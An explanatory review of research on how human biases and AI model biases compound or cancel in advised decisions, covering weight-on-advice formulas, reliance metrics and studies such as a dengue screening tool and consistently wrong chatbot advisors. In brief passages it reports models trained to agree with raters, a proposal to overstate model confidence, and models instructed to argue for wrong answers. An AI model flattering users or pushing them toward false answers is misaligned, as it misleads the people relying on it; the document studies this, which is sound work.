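# How model biases and human biases compound or cancel in AI-assisted decisions

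## What a model-assisted decision is and what counts as a bias in it

A model-assisted decision, or joint decision, is one that a person (the user) makes after seeing advice from an AI model. The advice is the model's answer, estimate or recommendation, with or without reasons. Both the user and the model can be wrong in a consistent direction. The joint decision may then be worse than the one the user would have made alone, better, or about the same.

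von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set up a simple case of this kind. They recruited 46 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them with little medical knowledge, and gave them a disease screening tool. On each trial the user read a list of unspecific symptoms for a fictitious patient and chose between the common cold, influenza and dengue fever, a tropical infection that is very rare in Europe. The tool then displayed its own diagnosis, and the user could keep the first choice or change it. Each user worked through 120 patients.

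Suppose a user picks influenza, then switches to dengue after seeing the tool's answer. The advice helped if the patient has dengue and did harm if the patient has influenza. Neither outcome shows that the user or the tool is biased, because a single error can occur without bias, and a bias becomes visible only over a run of cases.

### Bias and noise

Bias is error that leans the same way across cases. Noise is error that scatters in both directions and averages out.

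Suppose two nurses each predict how long four patients will stay in hospital, and every patient stays 10 days. The first nurse predicts 12, 13, 12 and 11 days, so her errors are +2, +3, +2 and +1. Her bias is the mean of these errors, +2 days. The second nurse predicts 6, 14, 7 and 13 days, so his errors are −4, +4, −3 and +3. They average to zero, so he has no bias, even though his error is larger than hers for every patient.

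The mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, which is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. This is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 for the first nurse and 0 + 12.5 = 12.5 for the second. Averaging the predictions of many people like the second nurse gives a figure close to 10, but averaging the predictions of people like the first gives a figure close to 12, however many there are.

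When the answers are categories, as with the three diseases, an error has no plus or minus sign, so bias appears as choosing some categories too often and others too rarely. A user who diagnoses dengue in 40 of 60 patients, when only 20 have it, leans towards dengue even if some of those 40 diagnoses are right.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and base rate neglect

Psychologists have catalogued a great many human biases. Three of them matter most for advised decisions.

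Anchoring occurs when a value seen earlier pulls an estimate towards it more than the information in that value justifies. In a demonstration described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

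A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so the whole 20-point gap is anchoring. A common measure of anchoring's strength is the gap between the answers divided by the gap between the anchors, here 20/55, or about 0.36. Anchoring on a model's advice is harder to judge, because a decent model's estimate does carry information and the user should move some way towards it.

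Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, trust or remember evidence more readily when it fits what one already believes. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) is the classic example of the seeking part. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples, which he marked as fitting or not. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". A student who suspects "going up in twos" and proposes 8, 10, 12 will hear that the triple fits, but this doesn't show which rule is right, because the triple fits both. Proposing 1, 2, 9 would have distinguished the two rules, because it fits only the correct one. Only six students announced the right rule at the first attempt, after trying an average of eight triples, many of them incompatible with their current guess. The 22 whose first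 announcement was wrong had tried an average of fewer than four, mostly ones that fit their guess.

The tendency to trust evidence that fits one's beliefs is closer to what happens when someone receives advice. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two purported studies of whether it deters crime, one concluding that it does and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that matched its own view more convincing. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith proposed that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs and search harder for refutations, and so judge those arguments weaker. Such scrutiny is useful, but applying it to only one side is a bias.

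Base rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. Tversky and Kahneman told some participants that a description came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. One description said that a man called Dick was married, able and well liked by his colleagues, and was written to give no clue to his profession. The probability that Dick was an engineer was therefore the share of engineers in the pool, 0.7 or 0.3. Participants answered 0.5 in both conditions, although they had used the shares correctly when they had no description.

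In medicine, the same neglect can produce very large errors. Von Felten and colleagues cite the standard example of breast cancer screening, in which 1% of the women have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 10% of women without cancer also test positive. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, 99 also test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 7% chance (8 in 107) of having cancer, but physicians often estimate it at close to 80%.

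Their own experiment described prevalence in words instead of percentages. Users read that the cold is the most prevalent human disease, that influenza is common, and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases of dengue. A user who considers this should choose the cold most often and dengue least, while one who ignores it will choose the three about equally often. This benchmark is open to question because it reflects prevalence outside the experiment, whereas the cases in one of the two conditions were split evenly among the three diseases. A user who chose evenly there would have counted as biased even though their choices matched the proportions on the screen. Any measurement of bias depends on which standard is chosen.

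### First answer, advice, final answer

The screening study uses what psychologists call the judge-advisor system, as do most experiments on advised decisions. The user answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and gave a final prediction and confidence rating.

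The user's first answer, given before seeing the advice, serves as the baseline. Without it, an experimenter who sees a user agree with the model cannot tell whether the user followed the advice or would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers cannot measure reliance when the first answer already matches the advice, so they usually set those cases aside.

The baseline has weaknesses. In many real settings, a user sees the model's output before forming any view, and committing to an answer first may change how a person treats the advice. The first answers can also shift during the experiment. After registering their plan, von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated exposure to the tool could affect what users chose before they saw its next diagnosis, so they added the trial number to their analysis. A separate group that never receives advice gives a cleaner comparison but requires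 more participants.

For numerical answers, researchers measure the influence of advice with a simple ratio:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a user first predicts a hospital stay of 12 days, sees a model's estimate of 8 days, and settles on 11, the weight is (11 − 12) / (8 − 12) = (−1) / (−4) = 0.25, which means the user moved a quarter of the way toward the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the user adopted it.

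*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio can fall outside that range. If the same user had moved away from the advice, to 13 days, the weight would be −0.25, and a final answer of 7 days would give 1.25. The ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the first answer is 12 days, the advice is 11 and the final answer is 9, the weight is 3, although the advice may have had little to do with the change. When the advice equals the first answer, the ratio is undefined.

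The same paper connects the weight to what the user believes about the model. Suppose the user weights the two estimates in proportion to their precision, and let r be the precision the user attributes to the model's estimate relative to their own first estimate. The weight on advice is then r / (1 + r). A user who considers the model equally precise (r = 1) should move halfway to its estimate, and one who considers it three times as precise should move three quarters of the way. The weight of 0.25 in the example corresponds to r = 1/3, so this user behaves as if the model were a third as precise as they are. This interpretation assumes that users combine estimates in this way, which an experimenter cannot take for granted.

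People typically move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found that they moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These figures concern advice in general and are only a rough guide to advice from language models.

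A weight measures how far the user moved toward the advice, but whether that movement was good depends on where the advice lay relative to the correct answer. Other measures account for this by counting how often users follow right advice and reject wrong advice. They also suit choices between categories, where there are no distances from which to calculate a weight.

### How a model comes to be biased

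One source of bias is the text that language models learn from, which was mostly written by people and contains their habits of judgment. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven language models for anchoring with methods taken from psychology. In one type of question, they asked a model whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asked how many it has. In another, they put an irrelevant number before the question, such as a slot machine's stopping point before a question about a pelican's weight. They repeated each question up to 100 times per condition and counted it as anchored only if the shift in the model's answers was both statistically significant and large.

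By that standard the models anchored on 22% to 61% of the questions. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, anchored most often, and the two that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, anchored least often. Newer models have since replaced all eleven, so the percentages describe only that generation. Huang and colleagues plausibly attribute such biases to human patterns in the training text, but their experiments measured the anchoring without tracing it to that text.

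Human labels are another source of bias. Many models learn from examples that people have classified, so they reproduce consistent mistakes in the labels. Collecting more examples labeled the same way would not correct those mistakes. Von Felten and colleagues note that if doctors have underdiagnosed heart disease in women, a model trained on their diagnoses may serve men better.

Training data can also have correct labels but the wrong mix of examples. The researchers in the screening study trained two versions of their tool. One was trained on equal numbers of dengue, cold and influenza cases. The other was trained on about 96,000 cases of dengue and only about 11,000 of cold and influenza combined, as might happen if someone collected the data during an outbreak. The skewed version scored 95.0% on its own training data, but answering "dengue" every time would have scored about 90%. On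 a separate test set, it scored 73.2%, compared with 81.9% for the balanced version.

Developers train chat models by having people compare answers, then making the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. When raters prefer answers that agree with them or sound confident, this training rewards agreement and confidence as well as accuracy. The model may then be biased in a different direction for each user, toward what that user already thinks.

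Some of these biases resemble the user's own, and a model that makes mistakes on the same cases as its user is less useful as a second opinion.

### Why experimenters often build the biased advisor themselves

An experimenter studying how a biased model affects users' decisions needs to know what the bias is. This is difficult with a commercial language model because its biases are many and only partly known, its answers vary from one user to the next, and its developer may replace it before the study is finished. The model may also make too few errors to show how a user handles wrong advice. At 95% accuracy, it would give a user three wrong answers in 60 cases. Many researchers therefore use a simulated advisor, which is a set of prepared answers with a planted error, presented to participants as the output of an AI.

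The screening tool was a halfway case because its two versions were real, if simple, trained models, but the researchers chose which outputs users saw. They showed 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each version. Both versions therefore appeared to be right exactly half the time, so any difference in users' behaviour between them had to come from how the errors were distributed rather than from overall accuracy.

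That control limits what the experiment can show. A tool that is wrong on every second patient is much worse than either version was on the test set, and users may be more suspicious of it than they would be of a better tool. The patients were also synthetic, generated from symptom lists on medical websites, which von Felten and colleagues acknowledge may limit how far the results apply to real patients. And because the experimenter decides how large the planted error is, this type of experiment can establish how such a bias would affect users, but not how common it is in the models people use.

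Users also cannot question a prepared answer or argue with it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants deciding on a charitable donation chatted with a live language model, chatted with another person, or received no advice. When the researchers gave the donation decision directly to the model, it donated the full £97 in all 20 queries. A simulation of the advisor based on those answers would have predicted a strong push towards giving. Participants judged the model more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, yet their final donations did not differ between the three conditions. Advice may well have more effect on a diagnosis, which, unlike a donation, has a correct answer, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about predicting a model's influence from its answers alone.

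## What it means for two biases to compound or cancel

Two biases compound when the joint decision is more biased than the user's decision would have been without the model, and cancel when it is less biased. This comparison uses the size of the bias and ignores its direction, so the biases compound if a user overestimates by 10 alone and underestimates by 14 with the model's advice.

An experimenter can compare the joint decision with one made by the user alone, by the model alone, or by the same user advised by an unbiased model. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion about the same advice.

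### When the weight on advice is fixed

Suppose a user's weight on advice, w, is the same in every case. Rearranging the formula for the weight gives:

final answer = (1 − w) × first answer + w × advice

Subtracting the correct answer from each of the three answers turns them into errors. Averaging the errors over many cases gives the biases:

joint bias = (1 − w) × user bias + w × model bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, based one of their tasks on this formula. Users set the weight before they saw the advice, so the weight could not depend on the advice itself.

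Suppose a teacher marks essays out of 100, gives 10 marks too many on average, and then moves 0.4 of the way to a model's suggested mark. If the model gives 20 marks too many on average, the joint bias is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = +14. With an unbiased model, it is +6, and with a model that gives 15 marks too few, it is 0.

| Model bias | Joint bias | Compared with the teacher alone (+10) |
|---|---|---|
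| +20 | +14 | compounding |
| +5 | +8 | partial cancellation |
| 0 | +6 | partial cancellation |
| −15 | 0 | complete cancellation |
| −40 | −10 | same size, opposite direction |
| −50 | −14 | compounding, in the opposite direction |

A model bias and a human bias in the same direction can therefore partly cancel if the model's is smaller, and biases in opposite directions can compound if the model's is large enough.

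The biases cancel completely only if the model's bias is −(1 − w)/w times the user's bias, so the required model bias depends on the user. The model that cancels this teacher's bias would produce a joint bias of −6 with a colleague who marks without bias and gives its advice the same weight. If the teacher's weight on the advice rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the teacher's joint bias with the model would be −10.

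Researchers have nevertheless considered distorting advice on purpose. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) includes a hypothetical user who overvalues their own answers and takes advice only when its confidence exceeds theirs by more than 0.1. The paper calculates how far a model should overstate its confidence so that such a user takes its advice. When the model's probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, the paper recommends no change, because overstating advice this uncertain would do more harm than good.

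The weight is hard to estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* put the weight on one AI advisor at 0.65 by fitting a statistical model to people's forecasts, but at 0.38 by averaging the weight-on-advice ratio over the same kind of rounds. For the teacher with the +20 model, these weights imply joint biases of +16.5 and +13.8. The researchers also cut off the ratios at 0 and 1, which is a common precaution against extreme values but erases any case in which a user moved past the advice.

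For any fixed weight between 0 and 1, the joint bias lies between the user's bias and the model's. It can be smaller in size than both if those two biases have opposite signs, but never larger than both.

### What each baseline can and cannot answer

With the +20 model, the teacher's bias rises from +10 to +14. A school deciding whether to use the model needs to know about this 4-mark increase. An unbiased model would have lowered the teacher's bias to +6, so a developer deciding whether to repair the model needs to know that its own bias accounts for 8 marks.

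The two comparisons can give opposite results. The +5 model reduces the teacher's bias from +10 to +8, which would look like a success in a study that compared advised teachers only with unadvised ones. A study that compared the +5 model only with an unbiased one would show that the model's bias made marking worse by 2 marks. Both findings would be correct, but a researcher would need to make both comparisons to find them.

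The unbiased model in such a comparison should also be correct about as often as the biased one, as in the dengue screening study. For numerical estimates, Glickman and Sharot instead used a noisy advisor whose errors were as large as the biased advisor's but not systematically too high or too low.

Comparing the joint decision with the model-alone baseline shows whether the user's involvement improves on the advice. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the usual formal definition of complementarity, which requires the joint decision to have a lower average loss, or penalty for error, than both the user alone and the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55%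 of the time, the model 73%, and people advised by the model 69%. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but their involvement lowered accuracy by 4 points compared with the model alone.

Most experiments don't allow the second comparison because they don't test the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on people working with generative AI from 420 papers, and only 171 of those results included the model alone. Across all 1,955, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. The researchers warn that experiments that test the model alone may differ from the rest in other ways. The figures also measure general performance, so they don't show the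 direction of the errors.

When the correct answers are known, an experimenter can easily add the missing baseline by running the model on the same cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) extends the idea to studies that randomize whether a decision maker sees advice, and its method can also evaluate models that were not part of the original study. In the case it examines, replacing a human judge with a risk score or a language model would have made the decisions worse.

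### How a joint bias can exceed both

A joint bias larger than the user's and the model's is possible only if some part of the fixed-weight calculation fails.

The weight may vary with the advice. If w̄ is the average weight, the formula gains a term:

joint bias = (1 − w̄) × user bias + w̄ × model bias + covariance(weight, advice − first answer)

The covariance is positive when the user gives more weight to advice that is higher than their own answer than to advice that is lower. If the average weight is 0.4 and the model is unbiased, the first two terms give the teacher a bias of +6. A covariance above 4 would then make the teacher more biased with the model's advice than without it.

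Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, illustrate the same mechanism with losses instead of biases. Their hypothetical user faces two equally common kinds of case. Working alone, the user has losses of 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.75, while the algorithm has losses of 0.35 and 0.65, an average of 0.50. The user gives their own judgment a weight of 0.9 in the first kind of case, where the algorithm is better, and 0.1 in the second kind, where the user is better. The average joint loss is 0.79, which is worse than either achieves alone. Weighting the two equally in every case would have given about 0.63.

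Only evidence from real users can show whether their weights vary in this way. In an experiment on pathology estimates, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) estimated that users gave an AI's value a weight of 0.60 when it fitted their own assessment and 0.43 when it did not, but the standard error of the 0.60 was as large as the difference between the two weights.

The model's advice may also depend on what the user tells it. Suppose a chat model gives 5 marks too many when it sees only the essay, but 20 too many when the teacher first mentions a generous mark of their own. The joint bias is again +14, more than both the teacher's +10 and the +5 that a test of the model alone would find. The formula still holds if "model bias" means the bias of the advice this teacher actually received, +20, rather than the +5 measured in isolation.

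Finally, the user's own judgment may drift. If repeated exposure to the +20 model raises the teacher's unaided bias from +10 to +15, the joint bias becomes 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = +17. The biases compound more than they would in a single decision, but the joint bias is still below +20. Drift raises the joint bias above the model's only if the user's own bias comes to exceed the model's. In Glickman and Sharot's study, users moved towards the model's bias without reaching it.

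### Four meanings of "amplification"

Researchers often say that AI "amplifies" human bias, and they mean at least four different things by it.

In its weakest sense, the one defined above, compounding means that a single decision is more biased with advice than it would have been without it. This requires only that the model be more biased than the user in the same direction and that the user give its advice some weight.

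A much stronger claim is that the joint bias exceeds both the user's and the model's. A fixed weighted average of the two biases cannot produce this result, and testing for it requires measuring the model's bias alone. If users move from +10 to +14 when assisted by a model with a bias of +20, the bias is amplified only in the weak sense, because it exceeds the users' original bias but not the model's.

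By compounding, other researchers mean drift, in which a user's first answers become more biased from one trial to the next. Glickman and Sharot measure this as "AI-induced bias", which is the bias in users' answers before they see each piece of advice, minus the same users' bias before they first used the model. A user could score zero on this measure and still make badly biased joint decisions by copying the advice every time.

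Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate drift from the rest of a model's influence. The immediate effect is the change when a person first receives advice, and the habituation effect is the further change from having received it on all earlier cases. The two add up to the total effect of using the model. Of the 274 randomized trials in their review, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

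Ignoring drift can distort the user-alone baseline. Many experimenters show advice on a random selection of cases and use the remaining cases for comparison. Suppose a teacher in such an experiment has drifted from +10 to +13. With the +20 model, the joint bias is +15.8. The model appears to add 2.8 marks of bias when the baseline is the same teacher's unadvised essays, but it adds 5.8 relative to a teacher who never used it.

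The remaining sense of "amplification" concerns retraining. Users' decisions, or a model's own outputs, become training data for the next model, which then advises more users. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that this loop embeds biases more deeply in each new model.

The loop alone does not seem to be enough to make bias grow. Suppose a developer trains each new model on the teacher's joint marks and the model reproduces their bias exactly. Starting from a model bias of +20, the next models have biases of +14, +11.6 and +10.6, which approach the teacher's own +10. The model's extra bias shrinks each time because the teacher's own bias stays at +10. If each model instead exaggerates the bias in its training data by half, the biases are +21, +21.6 and so on, approaching +22.5. With a weight of 0.4 on the model, bias grows without limit only if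 each model multiplies the bias in its training data by 2.5 or more.

The important quantity is therefore how much a model exaggerates the biases in its training data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites studies in which language models exaggerated such biases. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines models retrained on model outputs and proves a limit on how much bias can grow. It bounds each model's bias by the bias of its training data, and the bias of that data by the bias in the previous round. The limit is tight when a model's outputs closely match the proportions in its data.

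von Felten (2025), in *Beyond Isolation*, called for research on human and AI bias together, because a biased AI may amplify a person's biases while a well-calibrated one may reduce them. In their later screening study, von Felten and colleagues use the term "compound human-AI bias" for this interplay and prefer it to "bias amplification", since biases may interact in other ways than by amplifying each other. This is a fair objection to a word that settles the direction of the effect in advance. But the term covers cancellation as well as compounding, so a report of "compound human-AI bias" does not by itself mean that advice made anyone's decisions worse.

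### Cancellation on average, error in every group

A joint bias of zero can be misleading when it averages over different groups. Suppose half the essays come from the teacher's own school and half from another. Alone, the teacher gives the first group 25 marks too many and the second 5 too few, an average bias of +10. The model gives the first group 5 marks too few and the second 25 too few, an average of −15. If the model's weight is 0.4, the joint biases are +13 for the first group and −13 for the second. These average to zero, but both groups still receive the wrong marks. Pupils at the other school are worse off than with the teacher alone, since they now receive 13 marks too few instead of 5.

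Complementarity does not rule this out either. As Ferrario and colleagues note, it compares averages over a whole dataset, so an overall gain can coexist with failures in subgroups. Donahue and colleagues prove that if the joint loss in each group lies between the user's and the model's, complementarity implies that introducing the model makes decisions worse for at least one group, unless the user completely ignores the advice in every group where they are better than the model. To beat the model on average, the joint decision must beat it in at least one group. This can happen only where the user alone is better than the model, and there any weight on the advice makes the joint decision worse than the user's own.

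One remedy is to measure the size of the gap between groups for each user and ignore its direction, so that opposite biases cannot cancel. Daish, Dix and colleagues did this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), where 48 adults in the United States decided whether to grant parole. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with AI recommendations balanced across groups, and 32 with the same kind of recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between the rates at which a participant denied parole to Black and white candidates was 27.1 percentage points when participants decided alone, 18.8 with recommendations, and 14.4 when the chart was added.

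Ignoring the sign of each gap creates a new problem, because random variation then counts as bias. A participant who tossed a coin for every candidate would have no racial bias, but with four Black and four white candidates, their two denial rates would still differ by 27.3 percentage points on average. The expected gap is 19.6 points with eight candidates in each group and 14.0 with sixteen. These figures almost match the observed ones. The observed gaps between men and women were smaller than the coin-tosser's in all three conditions.

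Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions did not confound their results. The coin-toss figures make that hard to accept, at least for rates of denial, where the unequal numbers could explain the whole improvement. Giving each condition the same number of cases and reporting the signed bias for each group separately would avoid both problems.

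### Less bias, worse decisions

A model can also remove a user's bias and still make their decisions worse. Suppose the teacher's errors have a variance of 25. With a bias of +10, the teacher's mean squared error without the model is 100 + 25 = 125. The −15 model removes the bias completely, but suppose its errors have a variance of 900 and are uncorrelated with the teacher's. The joint variance is then 0.6² × 25 + 0.4² × 900 = 153. Since the joint bias is zero, the mean squared error is also 153, up from 125.

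This is still cancellation, since the definition concerns only bias. A school that cares about the average mark across a year group might accept the extra scatter, because it averages out over many pupils. An individual pupil would have more reason to prefer the teacher alone.

### Accurate advice and a more biased user

The definitions are harder to apply when the advice is right but the user still becomes more biased. A physician might work through a dengue outbreak with an accurate diagnostic model. Without the model, the physician would have diagnosed dengue too rarely, so the advice makes the joint decisions less biased. But the physician also comes to associate fever and aching joints with dengue. After moving to a hospital where the disease is rare and no model is available, they diagnose it far too often.

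The biases cancelled in the advised decisions, but the user acquired a new bias that appeared only later. No comparison made during the outbreak would have revealed it. Wang and Baiocchi define a separate effect for such cases, the difference between people who have just lost a model's advice and people who never had it. The second group is needed because a physician treating the same outbreak without a model might have learned the same habit from the patients.

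## How much people rely on a model, and whether they notice its bias

The weight users give a model's advice determines how much of the model's bias reaches the joint decision. If users weight each estimate by how precise they think it is, that weight should rise with their trust in the model and fall with their confidence in their own answer.

How much people say they rely on an AI system only moderately predicts how often they follow its recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between the two, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

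### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios for choices between categories that account for whether the advice was right. They cover only cases where the user's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, which leaves four possible outcomes.

Suppose a user judges whether 100 hotel reviews are genuine or fake. The user's first answer matches the model's in 55 cases, of which 45 are right and 10 wrong. The other 45 cases turn out as follows:

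| First answer | Advice | What the user does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | switches | correct AI reliance | 15 |
| wrong | right | keeps first answer | incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | 10 |
| right | wrong | keeps first answer | correct self-reliance | 14 |
| right | wrong | switches | incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) | 6 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of useful corrections that the user accepts, and relative self-reliance is the share of harmful ones that the user rejects:

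relative AI reliance = 15 / (15 + 10) = 0.60

relative self-reliance = 14 / (14 + 6) = 0.70

The user alone would have been right in 65 cases and the model in 70. If the user keeps every answer on which the two agreed, the joint decision is right in 45 + 15 + 14 = 74 cases, so this pair achieves complementarity.

The ratios leave out the 55 cases where the user initially agreed with the advice, because those cases can't be used to measure reliance and would make it look higher than it is. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines an "agreement fraction" as the share of all final decisions that match the advice. Here it is 76%, but a user who never looked at the advice would still score 55%. The "switch fraction", which counts only cases of initial disagreement, is 21 out of 45, or 47%.

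Both ratios leave out the cases in which the user and the model agreed, including the 10 in which both were wrong. A user and a model with the same bias could therefore score well on both ratios and still make badly biased decisions.

The two ratios also need to be read together, because a user who adopts all advice has a relative AI reliance of 1 but a relative self-reliance of 0. If a user switches equally often after right and wrong advice, the ratios add up to 1. For the user in the example they add up to 1.3, which shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance based on telling good advice from bad and acting on that judgment.

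Schemmer and colleagues' own participants did much worse. In their study, 100 people judged 16 hotel reviews with advice from a text classifier, an older, simpler kind of model than a chatbot. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was right on eight and wrong on eight. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance), and those whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so a general reluctance to switch explains both figures better than an ability to recognise wrong advice.

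### An advisor that is always wrong

People have switched answers much more readily after talking to a language model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and had them rate their confidence in each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered those again.

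In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" one half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

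| Experiment | Advisor | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | GPT-4.5 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | GPT-4.5 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | GPT-4.5 | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (same experiment) | GPT-4.5 | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (263 adults) | GPT-5 | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 (same experiment) | another participant | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

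Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the model less persuasive; the 10-point difference in Experiment 3 was not statistically significant. With feedback, people became more sceptical, but in Experiment 1 a model that had just been wrong four times still changed most people's minds.

The switching rates depend heavily on which question came last. In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about, with an average confidence of 21% to 23%. In Experiment 3, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Because that answer was correct, every switch in Experiment 3 was over-reliance, and the 48% in the table corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 0.52.

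Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that people who were 50% confident were about as easy to move towards a false answer as towards a true one. At 90% confidence, they estimated that the true answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. That advantage protects people only on questions they already have right, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

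The form of the advice also affected reliance. In Experiment 3, 42% of participants switched after a conversation and 17% after a one-line message giving the answer. The experiments gave no evidence that people need to build up trust in a model before relying on it. In first conversations in Experiment 4 where the advisor disagreed with the participant, 83% accepted GPT-5's answer and 50% accepted a human advisor's. The paper's headline comparison, 83% against 65%, also includes conversations in which the advisor agreed from the start.

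These figures do not measure how often language models mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the models to argue for assigned answers and picked questions that people did badly on. Participants' first answers were right only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. The unhelpful advisor's errors also had no consistent direction, unlike those of a model that always marks too generously. Still, an advisor that is always wrong on two-option questions is in principle as informative as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other option, but few participants seem to have used it that way.

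### Giving up "I don't know"

Users can also decline to answer, which the two reliance ratios don't count. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants had access to advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. In the paid conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table gives the results without advice, then with it.

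| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" | Correct | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% → 6% | not reported | not measured |
| 1b | no | 44% → 3% | not reported | not measured |
| 2 | no | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 30 → 76 |
| 2 | yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 38 → 74 |
| 3 | no | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | not measured |
| 3 | yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | not measured |
| 4 | no | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | not measured |
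| 4 | yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | not measured |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures come from different sets of participants, the first from Study 1b, the second from the pooled unpaid conditions of Studies 2 to 4, and the third from Study 2. Even without AI, far fewer people declined to answer in Study 2 than in Study 1b, possibly because being asked to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

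In Studies 1 to 3, participants chose whether to see the advice, and in the unpaid condition of Study 2 they requested it for an average of 5.4 of the six questions. In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically and had much the same effect. Payment made people request advice less often and answer more accurately, but following the model still cost them money. In the paid condition of Study 3, the percentages imply an average loss of about 6 cents per question with AI and half a cent without it.

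Accuracy fell largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. They looked for details too minor to appear in much online text, and Step 3.5 Flash got almost all of them wrong. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but were often right on the others. People who followed those models would probably have scored much better.

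Participants' reliance on the model could still have been sensible even though its advice was wrong. They did not know that someone had picked the questions to make the model fail, and a person whose chatbot usually answers film questions correctly has good reason to prefer its answer to "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was wrong, this reliance cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same extent.

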